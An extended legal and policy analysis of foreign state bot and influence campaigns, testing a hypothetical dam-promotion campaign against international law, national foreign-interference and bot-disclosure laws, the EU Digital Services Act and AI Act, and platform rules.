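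A campaign against a dissident can succeed without changing anyone's opinion if it silences the dissident or makes them impossible to find. The best evidence is the impersonation campaign against Hui Bo on X. Other attempts got less far. The users behind the data-centre posts also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks on him.

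NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group that opposes war with Iran, says in *Engineered Fear* that coordinated trolling drove people out of public life, particularly women, queer Iranians and younger activists. NIAC is describing attacks on its own side and does not count how many people withdrew. But surveys of the general public would miss this kind of harm, because the targets are a few hundred people who respond by saying less.

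#### Trust in what is real

In October 2026, a claim spread online that Ukrainian strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. People pointed to supposed falls in posting by supporters of Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Trump's MAGA movement. Graphika tested the claim and found no notable decline (*Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*). DiResta (2026) also found that the evidence didn't support it (*The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*).

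People who shared the claim were treating large numbers of their political opponents as foreign software. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect in a similar way, by convincing Americans that it had worked and so leading them to doubt their elections. They did not test this, and Americans had other reasons for distrust. Still, announcing 200,000 bots without saying how many people saw them may frighten more people than the bots did, which is a good reason for governments and companies to publish reach figures when they expose a campaign.

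### What a regulator would have to prove

Suppose B passed a law against foreign campaigns that change public opinion. To convict anyone over the dam, prosecutors would need to know who saw the posts, what those people thought beforehand, and what they would have thought without them. Eady and colleagues had a panel, its members' feeds and a list of the accounts responsible, and could still rule out only fairly large effects. Platforms now share less data than Twitter did then. Prosecutors could use such a law against very few campaigns. The international rule that requires coercion raises a similar difficulty, since it is hard to show that bots forced a state to do anything.

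A law against deception would still require evidence linking the fake citizens to A's government, but it would apply even if the posts persuaded nobody.

The weak evidence of persuasion matters for how strict the law should be. If most campaigns barely move opinion, B's government will struggle to justify blocking a whole platform or requiring every user to prove their identity, but it can more easily defend removing fake accounts and naming the sponsor. A court can punish the harassment of exiles without asking whether anyone's opinion changed, because the victim can describe the threats and false complaints.

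## What existing international law forbids

Suppose the dam campaign runs in the last month before a general election in B. One large party wants A's engineers to build a second dam, and its main rival wants to cancel the project. A's foreign ministry orders a contractor to run the 600 accounts as before and to add posts saying the rival party would let the turbines rust. Nobody hacks a computer or tampers with a ballot. B can prove the ministry gave the order, so the accounts' activity counts as A's own conduct.

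International law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which binds all states. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Government statements about the law are therefore evidence of what the law is, and many governments have published position papers on how it applies online.

*Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hwang and Rosen, 2017) surveyed the law on online manipulation between states and found a patchwork that covered such campaigns only in special circumstances. It examined sovereignty, the law of war, human rights, crime and telecommunications, but had no separate heading for the rule against intervention, which most of the later argument concerns.

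### The rule against intervention

The International Court of Justice set out the standard version of the rule against intervention in its 1986 judgment on American support for the contras in Nicaragua. A state may not use "methods of coercion" to influence a matter that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy.

Choosing a government is clearly a matter for each state to decide freely, so whether a bot campaign aimed at a foreign election is a prohibited intervention depends on whether it is coercive. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. The case concerned armed rebels and mined harbours, and the court said it would define only the parts of the rule that the dispute required. It gave force as the obvious example of coercion and left open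 what else might qualify.

On the usual reading, the 600 accounts coerce nobody, because B's citizens can still vote as they like and B's next government can still cancel the dam. The CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, reached a similar result for a hypothetical case, *Scenario 01*, in which a state conducts a series of operations before another country's election. The centre's *Prohibition of intervention* says that influence operations aimed at voters would probably not be coercive. Manipulating the results probably would be, because the victim could no longer choose its representatives by a free vote.

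The answer could change if the accounts told the rival party's supporters that voting had moved to the next day. People who believed the lie would lose their vote, much as if someone had removed them from the electoral register.

### Can deception coerce?

Some lawyers think the usual reading of the non-intervention rule is too narrow. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, argues that a disinformation campaign is coercive if it aims to manipulate a population's views or paralyse policy. Corn's *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* makes a similar argument based on concealment. The rule exists to protect a state's free choice, and, as the think tank R Street summarises the paper, covert deception can also subvert a state's free will.

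Corn's argument fits the dam case better than an argument about disinformation does, because the embassy's claim may be true. If hidden manipulation makes a campaign coercive, A could be in breach without publishing anything false about the dam.

The law of treaties gives Corn some support, because a state may ask to be released from a treaty that another state tricked it into signing. But the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers fraud and coercion in separate articles, with different consequences. A treaty obtained by the threat of force is void from the start, whereas fraud only gives the victim grounds to challenge the treaty. This suggests deception can undermine a choice without being a form of coercion.

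A broad definition could also cover much ordinary diplomacy. Governments lobby foreign politicians, pay for foreign broadcasts and exaggerate to try to change what other countries decide. Limiting the rule to covert deception would exclude much of this, but it would still cover a spy who briefs a journalist anonymously. If every such act were an unlawful intervention, most large states would be breaking the law routinely.

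Lawyers also disagree about whether a campaign must succeed to be unlawful. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* requires a causal link between the activity and a change in the target state's behaviour. The African Union considers an unsuccessful attempt unlawful too. This could decide almost every case, because B could more easily use the ministry's order to show what A was trying to do than prove that the accounts had changed B's policy.

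### What governments have said

No international court has ruled on whether a social media campaign can breach the rule. Governments' published positions, which the CCDCOE collects, differ widely on disinformation. The last column of the table applies each position to the dam case, which no government has done itself.

| Position | What counts as coercion | Do the 600 accounts breach the rule? |
|---|---|---|
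| Iran's armed forces, 2020 | "Engineering" public opinion just before an election may count | Probably |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | Election disinformation about candidates, polls or results may count; intent is enough | Probably, if the claim about the turbines is false |
| Austria, 2024 | Large disinformation campaigns, if the aim is to force a state to change its behaviour | Only if A means to force B's hand |
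| Germany, 2021 | Disinformation that deliberately incites riots and so obstructs an election; possibly campaigns that badly erode trust or keep large groups from voting | Probably not |
| Poland, 2022 | Wide, targeted disinformation, especially if it causes unrest | Probably not |
| New Zealand, 2020 | Prolonged, coordinated disinformation that significantly undermines public health efforts in a pandemic | Probably not |
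| Norway, 2021 | Leaking hacked material to sway voters, but not mere persuasion | No |
| Denmark, 2023 | Acts designed to have a decisive effect, but not persuasion or public diplomacy | No |
| Canada, 2022 | Acts that deprive a state of free choice, but not persuasion or propaganda | No |
| Czech Republic, 2024 | Acts that deprive a state of control, but not propaganda | No |

Governments that accept that disinformation can be coercive mostly have in mind effects more drastic than a trending hashtag. Germany compares inciting riots with supporting insurgents, and warns against assuming coercion too early. Austria's example goes further, treating a campaign of false corruption stories that causes a government to resign as a breach of international law. Austria also says that openly criticising another state's human rights record on social media is lawful, so an embassy's own posts would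 normally be lawful.

Some governments' conduct seems inconsistent with their published positions. Iran's armed forces condemned mass messages to voters meant to affect another country's election, yet investigators linked Iran to the agent-run accounts that attacked the Republican Party before the 2026 midterm elections. New Zealand's pandemic example closely resembles the US military's anti-Sinovac campaign. In 2021, the year that campaign ended, the United States wrote that coercive interference with a state's ability to protect its people's health could violate international law. Whether the campaign's posts about pork gelatine were coercive by that standard is debatable.

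In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of foreign interference, as Lipovský notes in an article on whether the rule against intervention suits such campaigns. Repeating an election is a far more visible effect than a shift in opinion. But Romanian judges, not the people behind the accounts, cancelled the vote, and Romania's 2021 position paper requires both a coercive act and a causal link between the act and its effect. A lawyer for the accused state would argue that Romania chose freely to annul the vote.

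Whether a campaign breaches international law affects how the targeted state may respond. It can impose sanctions or expel diplomats in either case, as the United States did when it expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in the 2016 election. If the campaign is a breach, the targeted state may also take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own obligations to the responsible state until the campaign stops.

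### Sovereignty

A state may violate another state's sovereignty, its right to govern its own territory without outside interference, even without coercing it. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only the idea behind rules such as non-intervention. Britain holds that the general concept of sovereignty does not separately prohibit cyber operations. Austria, Poland and Switzerland hold that it does, and that an operation can violate sovereignty without amounting to a prohibited intervention. American officials wrote in 2016 that government lawyers were still studying the question.

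Those who accept the rule still need a test for when a state has broken it. In a July 2026 debate, Costa Rica's delegate listed physical damage, loss of functionality and interference with governmental functions as criteria, according to an automated transcript (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). The 600 accounts cause neither physical damage nor loss of functionality. Running an election is a governmental function, but the accounts don't interfere with the ballot papers or the count. They try to persuade voters, which is not a governmental function, since parties, newspapers and relatives do it too.

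The traditional concept of sovereignty is also territorial. In 1986 the International Court of Justice described sovereignty as extending to a state's waters and airspace, but A's office can post to B's public without sending anything physical into B. The posts may be stored on an American company's servers. Hwang and Rosen note that a state claiming a breach would have to treat an intrusion into public opinion like a physical one. They cite a 2005 article whose author thought sovereignty would first have to expand to include "the hearts and minds of the people".

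According to *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to the law of cyber operations written by a group of international lawyers, sending propaganda into another state does not generally violate its sovereignty. Propaganda meant to incite civil unrest may still breach the rule against intervention.

The duty of due diligence might help B, though not much. Many states accept this duty, under which a state should not knowingly let others use its territory to harm the rights of another state. If B could not prove that A's ministry had ordered the campaign, it could still notify A and ask it to stop the contractor. South Africa's delegate told the July debate that a state in A's position must take reasonable steps. But the duty covers only internationally wrongful acts, so B would still have to show that the campaign was coercive.

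Some scholars prefer to rely on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status, because it protects voters directly and can be violated without coercion. But courts and governments have mostly applied it to colonies and occupied territories, and people targeted by a bot campaign still hold their election and choose the winner.

### Force and self-defence

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence after an armed attack. A 1974 General Assembly resolution lists invasion, bombardment and blockade among its examples of aggression, and running the 600 accounts doesn't resemble any of these.

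In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that funding the contras was unlawful intervention but not, by itself, a use of force. Funding a bot campaign must therefore fall short of a use of force too. The court also held that states may not respond collectively with force unless there has been an armed attack, so a targeted state's allies could not lawfully use force on its behalf. NATO's collective defence commitment has the same requirement.

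Bot messages might justify self-defence in the narrow case where they are part of a physical attack. Hwang and Rosen describe terrorists who set off bombs in a city and use spambots to promote fake messages that send people towards the danger. They warn that a right of self-defence against propaganda would be dangerous without such an attack. A government that wanted a war could exaggerate a campaign as a pretext.

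### Propaganda for war and incitement

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, requires states to outlaw propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The committee that monitors the treaty says the ban on war propaganda covers propaganda that threatens or results in aggression, whether its aims are domestic or foreign.

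Nothing the dam accounts post comes close to what Article 20 prohibits. The article would apply if they called on one ethnic group to attack another's polling stations, and it would apply to the formerly commercial bots that called for violence during the Kashmir conflict. Because it covers only hatred and war propaganda, it leaves out most documented campaigns, including Doppelganger's copied newspapers and Spamouflage's cartoons of Japan's prime minister.

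Article 20 is also weak where it does apply. A 2007 study cited by Hwang and Rosen found that many states had refused to implement the ban on war propaganda, mainly because the term is vague and threatens free speech. The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict free speech. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The monitoring committee relies mostly on governments' own reports, and in 2015 it counted 79 countries whose reports were overdue.

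Individuals who incite genocide commit a crime, and states that do so breach international law. In 2003 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted media leaders, including founders of the radio station RTLM, which had urged listeners to take up arms against the Tutsi. An appeals chamber overturned some of the convictions in 2007 but upheld one founder's conviction for incitement. Prosecutors had extensive evidence connecting the broadcasts to killings.

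In the Nicaragua case, the judges also considered a manual on psychological operations that the United States had produced and given to the contras. They found that by doing so it had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law. A state can therefore breach international law through words, but in both cases the words encouraged people to commit violence.

### Freedom of expression limits the response

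Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information of all kinds "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals.

The right to freedom of expression belongs to people, so A's ministry cannot claim it for its 600 invented citizens. B's citizens do have that right, and some may want to read the embassy's posts. Removing the contractor's accounts would hardly affect their right, but blocking the embassy or the whole platform would. The Covenant's monitoring committee said in 2011 that general bans on particular websites are usually incompatible with Article 19.

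Portugal's delegate made a similar distinction in July 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate said states may fight online disinformation campaigns that they identify through "artificial behavior", but must protect their citizens' expression across borders, including anonymous expression. Protecting anonymous expression would also rule out a law requiring every user in B to prove their identity.

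The Covenant gives B a reason to act as well. Article 25 guarantees genuine elections, and in 1996 the committee interpreted this to mean that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". That phrase describes the dam campaign better than "coercion" does. But the Covenant mainly obliges each state to respect and protect the rights of people within its own territory and jurisdiction. It therefore supports a law in B to protect B's voters, but gives B little basis for a claim against A.

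### Earlier attempts to govern foreign propaganda

Governments have tried since the 1930s to write rules for cross-border propaganda, and the rules they produced were broader than any that apply to the dam campaign today.

The most ambitious was a 1936 League of Nations treaty on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace. Its members promised to stop radio broadcasts from their territory that incited war or urged people in another country to acts that threatened internal order. They also promised to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. The treaty applied whether or not a broadcast had coerced anyone. If A and B both belonged to it and it covered social media, a knowing lie about the turbines could breach it.

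Britain, France and about twenty other states joined the 1936 League of Nations convention on broadcasting before or early in the Second World War. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States did not, so the treaty did not bind the governments whose broadcasts worried its members most. The Soviet Union signed in 1936 but ratified only in 1983. Several of its allies also joined in the 1980s, while Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia withdrew. The treaty is still formally in force, though governments hardly ever invoke it.

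In 1981 the UN General Assembly declared that states must abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another state's internal affairs. It added that states had a right and a duty to combat false or distorted news that amounted to interference. The declaration passed by 120 votes to 22, with six abstentions. The United States and most of its Western allies voted against it.

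The 1981 text would quite easily cover the accounts' attacks on the rival party, though perhaps not their praise of the dam. But General Assembly declarations are not binding in themselves. They can be evidence of what states accept as custom, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice used the 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which the Assembly had adopted without a vote, in this way. The 1981 text is much weaker evidence because 22 states, including several of the main broadcasting powers, rejected it. In 2018, a Russian-sponsored resolution on information security, which passed by 119 votes to 46, repeated its passages on hostile propaganda and false news in the preamble.

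In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted principles for satellite television broadcast directly into homes abroad. A state that planned such a service was to notify the receiving countries, consult any that asked, and begin only on the basis of agreements with them. The vote was 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions, and the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan voted against. Satellite channels spread in the 1990s largely without such agreements. A similar principle today would require a state to get another state's permission before addressing its public, which would end much open diplomacy as well as bot campaigns.

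The opponents in the 1980s feared that governments jamming the BBC and Voice of America would use the rules to justify it. Similar fears affect the debate now, because governments can call almost anything disinformation. In July 2026, Ukraine's delegate "reported" a speech by a Russian delegate at the same meeting as a disinformation attempt, so that nobody would spread it. Everyone knew which government was speaking, so a rule against hidden sponsors would not have applied to the speech.

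### What has changed since 2017

Hwang and Rosen also looked outside human rights and the law of war. Treaties on extradition and on sharing evidence usually cover particular crimes, and states had not agreed on a crime of online manipulation. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, dealt mainly with technical standards. The United States, Germany, Japan and Canada had refused to sign a 2012 treaty that they feared would extend its role to the internet. Hwang and Rosen thought regional groups such as the EU were more promising, and suggested new agreements on transparency and investigation.

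The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in October 2025, and Russia's delegate said in July 2026 that 78 countries had signed it. It deals mainly with breaking into computer systems, online fraud and child sexual abuse material, so it would not criminalize opening 600 false accounts to praise a dam.

The larger change is in what governments say. The EU's delegate told the July meeting that more than 100 states had published positions, individually or together, on how international law applies online. That figure calls for some caution because about 80 of those states are covered by just two regional texts, one from the African Union's 55 members and one from the EU's 27. Even so, Hwang and Rosen had almost no such positions to work with. The CCDCOE collection shows that governments now discuss disinformation specifically and disagree about it openly.

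UN groups have moved more slowly because they work by consensus. Groups of government experts agreed in 2013 and 2015 that international law applies to what states do online. In 2021 the last such group, which included American, Russian and Chinese experts, noted a "worrying increase" in states' covert online information campaigns to influence other countries. It described these campaigns as a threat to trust and possibly to peace, but did not say they were illegal.

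A working group open to all UN members then met for four years. It adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The body's full name refers to information and communications technologies "in the context of international security". Its members' first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement even on how to word an agenda item, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

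In the July debate on international law, most speakers wanted to work out how existing rules apply, while Russia, with support from China, Iran and others, called for a new treaty. New Zealand's delegate singled out non-intervention for more discussion, saying that states agree coercive operations breach the rule but that the threshold at which an operation becomes coercive "is less settled". Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, put sovereignty and non-intervention at the top of a list of five subjects.

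The Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Many delegations want the groups to test the law on realistic scenarios, but most of the scenarios they proposed in July concern attacks on hospitals, water systems and power networks. A scenario in which a network of fake accounts poses as citizens before an election would be a better test of where coercion begins.

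## National and regional laws that reach foreign bot campaigns

B can legislate before other governments agree on what counts as coercion. Its parliament can make it a crime to pose as B's citizens on a foreign ministry's orders, and prosecutors would not have to show that the posts forced anyone to do anything. But A's contractor, its staff and its servers are all outside B, so national laws tend to target what the state can reach, such as a local helper, a web domain, the platform that hosts the accounts or the way an automated account describes itself.

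### The people behind the accounts

#### Registration

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) allows foreign propaganda but requires the people who spread it to identify themselves. Anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States at a foreign government's direction must register with the Justice Department, report the contracts and payments, and label the material. If the dam campaign targeted Americans and A hired a Washington firm to run it, the firm would have to label the posts as the work of A's agent, so the campaign could no longer hide A's role.

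A contractor that stays in A's capital can ignore the act, since nobody there will arrest its staff. Since 2025 the act has also been less of a threat to the Washington firm. In a February 2025 memo quoted by fara.us, Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, limited criminal charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the department's FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. Foley & Lardner's *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws* notes that the unit survived intact. Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues call the retreat from enforcement the theme of 2025 in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, although fara.us reports that a Trump memo revived enforcement later that year.

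Bondi's stated reasons included the risk of "weaponization", meaning that prosecutors might use the law against political opponents. Russia's experience supports the worry. In 2012 it adopted a "foreign agent" law for organisations with foreign funding, and in December 2021 its Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, for failing to use the label. The American act is narrower because foreign money alone doesn't make someone an agent; the person must act at a foreign sponsor's request or direction. B would need the same limit to expose A's contractor without branding every charity that takes a foreign grant a foreign agent.

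#### A crime of foreign interference

Britain's National Security Act 2023 goes beyond registration by making foreign interference a crime. Under section 13, prosecutors must prove that the accused acted for a foreign power and knew or should have known it. They must also prove that the accused used a prohibited method and either intended to cause a particular effect, such as interfering with how people take part in politics, or was reckless about causing it. One prohibited method is misrepresentation, which includes people lying about their identity even if the information they share is true.

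This wording fits the dam campaign better than anything in international law. A clerk in A who poses as an engineer from B misrepresents who is speaking, even if electricity prices really did halve. Prosecutors would have to prove that the clerk intended to interfere in politics or was reckless about doing so, but they would not have to prove that any voter changed their mind.

In May 2026 a London jury considered section 13 in a surveillance case. The Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS secures convictions in Hong Kong unlawful surveillance case* describes how Bill Yuen, who worked at Hong Kong's trade office in London, and Peter Wai, a former Border Force officer, gathered information on exiled dissidents, including their addresses, cars and social media accounts. Wai searched Home Office databases for personal data while off duty. The jury convicted both men of assisting a foreign intelligence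 service, under section 3 of the same act, but could not reach a verdict on the foreign interference charges. A hung jury does not acquit anyone or interpret the law, so the case leaves open how section 13 would apply to fake accounts.

Cheema Grubb (2026), in *R v Yuen and Wai Sentencing Remarks*, dated the offence from 20 December 2023, the day the act's new offences took effect, to 2 May 2024. The judge had no sentencing guidelines specific to the offence and had to reason from comparable cases.

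Prosecutors won the convictions with months of encrypted messages, call records and financial evidence showing that people linked to the Hong Kong authorities had given the men tasks and paid them. Police could collect that evidence because the two men worked in Britain, but they could not do the same in A's capital. Section 13 is therefore more useful against local helpers, such as the company that recruited 600 real engineers for A. It would not cover people like the staff of the fake research centre in Latin America if they had no reason to suspect who employed them.

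Australia's experience also suggests that such laws will produce few cases. The Australian Federal Police's *First foreign interference guilty verdict* (2023) announced the first conviction, five years after parliament created the offences. A Melbourne man had tried to win favour with a federal minister, and the case did not involve bots.

Section 13 is broad enough to cover fake accounts, but that breadth could also threaten people with good reason to hide their identity. An exile who campaigns under a false name with help from a friendly foreign government also misrepresents their identity for a political purpose. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the exile acted for that government, and Britain has an independent reviewer who reports to Parliament on the act, starting with a report on 2024 (Hall, 2025, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*). A country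 with less independent courts could adopt the same wording without either protection.

#### Indictments, seizures and sanctions

When the operators are abroad, a government can still accuse them publicly, take their property or forbid its own citizens to trade with them.

The 2018 US indictment over the Internet Research Agency publicly identified people and described their methods, but it never led to a trial. A trial can reveal how investigators got their information, so a government with good intelligence may prefer to avoid one.

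Seizing property worked better against Meliorator, the Russian bot farm, which needed two email domains to register new accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice said that using US-based domains for Russia's security service broke an economic sanctions law and that paying for them broke money-laundering law, so American authorities did not need a law on bots or propaganda. Court warrants let investigators search the accounts, but X suspended those still active. According to GovConExec's *US-Led Partnership Moves to Unplug Social Media-Based Russian Disinformation Campaign*, the company did so voluntarily because the accounts had broken its terms of service.

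That approach depends on the operators' mistake of buying their domains from an American company. Doppelganger's operators could cheaply replace the domains they lost.

Sanctions on the two Moscow contractors behind Doppelganger followed a similar pattern. Ministers can impose sanctions without a criminal trial, typically freezing the target's assets in their country and barring people there from paying or supplying it. But a contractor that works for the Kremlin and keeps its money in Moscow may lose little, and posts in Doppelganger's style continued after the sanctions. Sanctions would probably hurt a commercial firm such as Smaat more. The Saudi company also listed multinational brands as clients, and few of them would keep paying a firm under American sanctions.

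The United States has since reduced its capacity in this area. Fortune (2025) reported that the Justice Department had disbanded the team that seized Russian oligarchs' assets.

### The platform

The company that hosts the 600 accounts probably sells advertising in B, so unlike A's contractor, it has business there to lose. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses this leverage. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

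The duty applies no matter who runs the accounts. If a platform's ranking software lets 600 accounts posing as citizens push a hashtag into strangers' feeds, the Commission can ask what the company did about that weakness without first proving that A's ministry paid for the campaign.

#### TikTok and Romania's election

Romania's 2024 presidential election tested the EU's Digital Services Act in the law's first year of full operation. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round in November. Romanian authorities then sent the European Commission classified documents about large disinformation campaigns on TikTok, which bot networks had allegedly amplified. In December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) reports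 that the proceedings cover TikTok's policies on political advertising and the risk that people could use coordinated fake activity or automation to manipulate its recommendations.

The European Commission's investigation of TikTok over the Romanian elections was still open in October 2026. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still demanding a lot of information from the company and could add evidence from other European elections to the case. He said the Commission wants the result to reflect only the voters' choice and does not try to decide who should win. TikTok said it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

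Romania held a new presidential election in May 2025, before the Commission had decided whether TikTok had done anything wrong. In a letter during the original campaign, twenty-one Romanian civil society organisations had criticised TikTok, the Commission and Romania's regulator, and accused national authorities of bypassing the DSA with haphazard attempts to restrict speech. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) reported the letter but described it as premature to say that the law had failed. That judgement was fair in December 2024 but is harder to defend after nearly two years without a decision.

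The law may have achieved more through preparation than through punishment. Before the repeat election, Romania's regulator brought platforms, officials and civil society groups together for a stress test, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*. The Commission says it also monitored TikTok's changes. Neither fact shows how much the preparation helped, because nobody can observe the same election without it.

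#### What enforcement has produced

The Commission has moved faster on other subjects.

| Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Election risks, including automated manipulation | Opened December 2024; still open October 2026 |
| X | Paid checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Advertising records | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
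| Temu | Assessment of risks from illegal products | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit hole" effect of its feed | Preliminary finding of breach, November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding of breach, December 2026 |

The fine on X was the first under the DSA (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). TikTok made commitments on the same day, which eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes. Neither this fine nor the second, on Temu, punished a platform for letting a foreign bot campaign run. The Temu decision is still relevant because it rested heavily on the company's failure to assess its own risks properly, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to a platform that had barely looked for fake accounts before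 an election.

The Commission fined X partly for denying eligible researchers access to public data. Under a plan the Commission accepted in July 2026, X must give them that access free of charge and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from collecting public posts automatically. This could help researchers expose foreign campaigns. They would not see login records, but they could test claims like X's announcement of a 200,000-account bot farm.

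It is uncertain how well X's plan will work. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. X has until January 2027 to carry out the measures, and an outside auditor must then check them. Elon Musk is asking a court to overturn the fine. In September 2026 the US government announced that it would join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

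The Commission is also investigating information manipulation on X more broadly, and that inquiry continued after the fine, according to Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*. The European Parliament wants stronger action, and on 15 September 2026 it adopted recommendations on foreign interference by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026).

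A platform threatened with a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe, harming people such as the fans and activists whom coordination detectors misclassify as bots. The DSA addresses this by requiring measures that are proportionate as well as effective. Outsiders can judge whether a platform has met both requirements only if they can see what it removed, which is another reason the dispute over researchers' access matters.

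### The automation

A law can also require bots to identify themselves. The best-known example is California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, which took effect in July 2019. *Social Media Bots* (Stricklin 2020), a study for the US military research organisation CNA, sets out its terms. The act covers accounts on which software performs all or substantially all actions. An operator breaks the law by using such an account to communicate with someone in California while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive that person about the message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly labels the account as a bot is not liable.

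If the dam campaign targeted Californians, the law wouldn't apply to it in its original form, because it sells nothing and concerns no vote. If the accounts attacked a party before an election, they would meet the condition about voting. A prosecutor would still have to prove knowing deception about the content, which would be difficult if the posts were true. Accounts that clerks ran partly by hand might fall outside the definition of a bot. A could also comply by adding "automated account" to all 600 profiles, without mentioning that a foreign ministry was paying.

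It is also unclear who would enforce the law against a contractor in another country. Stricklin doubted that one state could punish users elsewhere for targeting its residents, and suggested that trying to do so might unlawfully interfere with interstate or international commerce. Four years later, Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) still found no clear route to enforcement in *Sleeper Social Bots*.

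#### Why the American law is so narrow

California's legislators first drafted a bill that covered all bots, then narrowed it because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue in a 2019 law review article, summarised by Stricklin, that this protection extends to bots because people use bots to speak and other people have a right to read what the bots post.

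On this view, a compulsory label is forced speech, and the government must show that it serves an important purpose without reaching further than necessary. That is difficult because the harm usually comes from many bots working together, so labelling any one of them achieves little. Lamo and Calo think that legislators can justify rules more easily for advertising and electioneering, the two uses that California kept. They also warn that a person wrongly accused of being a bot may have to give up their anonymity to prove they are human, and American courts protect anonymous speech.

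The US Constitution also protects readers of foreign propaganda. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. But in 1987 the Court allowed the government to keep applying the "political propaganda" label in the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to three Canadian films. These decisions suggest that a law requiring foreign sponsors to be named is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one that blocks their messages.

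The US Congress has not passed a law on social media bots. Senator Dianne Feinstein's bill, introduced in 2018 and again in 2019, would have made platforms require bots to disclose themselves and barred candidates and parties from using bots in some political advertising, but it never left committee. A bill in Washington State would have given platforms 72 hours to investigate each account that a user reported as a bot. Organised groups could easily have abused this rule by reporting their opponents.

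The US also can't easily copy the DSA, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. Congress can create exceptions, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018, but a regulator can't.

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI rather than social media accounts as such. Companies that supply AI systems meant to talk with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

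The duty to label AI-written text would not apply to a simple script that reposts the embassy's messages, because the script writes nothing. An office that used a language model might claim the exception by having a clerk check each post, but it would also have to accept editorial responsibility, which a covert sponsor is unlikely to do openly. The exception fits the app with 600 real engineers much better, since each engineer approves a post and publishes it under their own name. Kunst and colleagues argue that approval by a real citizen "legally launders" machine-written text, because the AI Act and Section 230 both divide speech into human and automated. The engineers' readers might learn nothing about the software or about A.

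### The platforms' own rules

Platforms usually remove the accounts, and they can do so without a court order or proof that a state is involved. Stricklin examined six platforms, including Facebook and Twitter, and found that they rarely put their rules on bots in one place. The rules fell into four groups: automation, fake accounts and misrepresentation, spam, and artificial amplification. The dam accounts could break rules in all four groups because they run on software, pretend to be citizens of B, post repetitive messages and inflate a hashtag. A platform that found them could warn the operators, show the posts to fewer people, close the accounts or sue.

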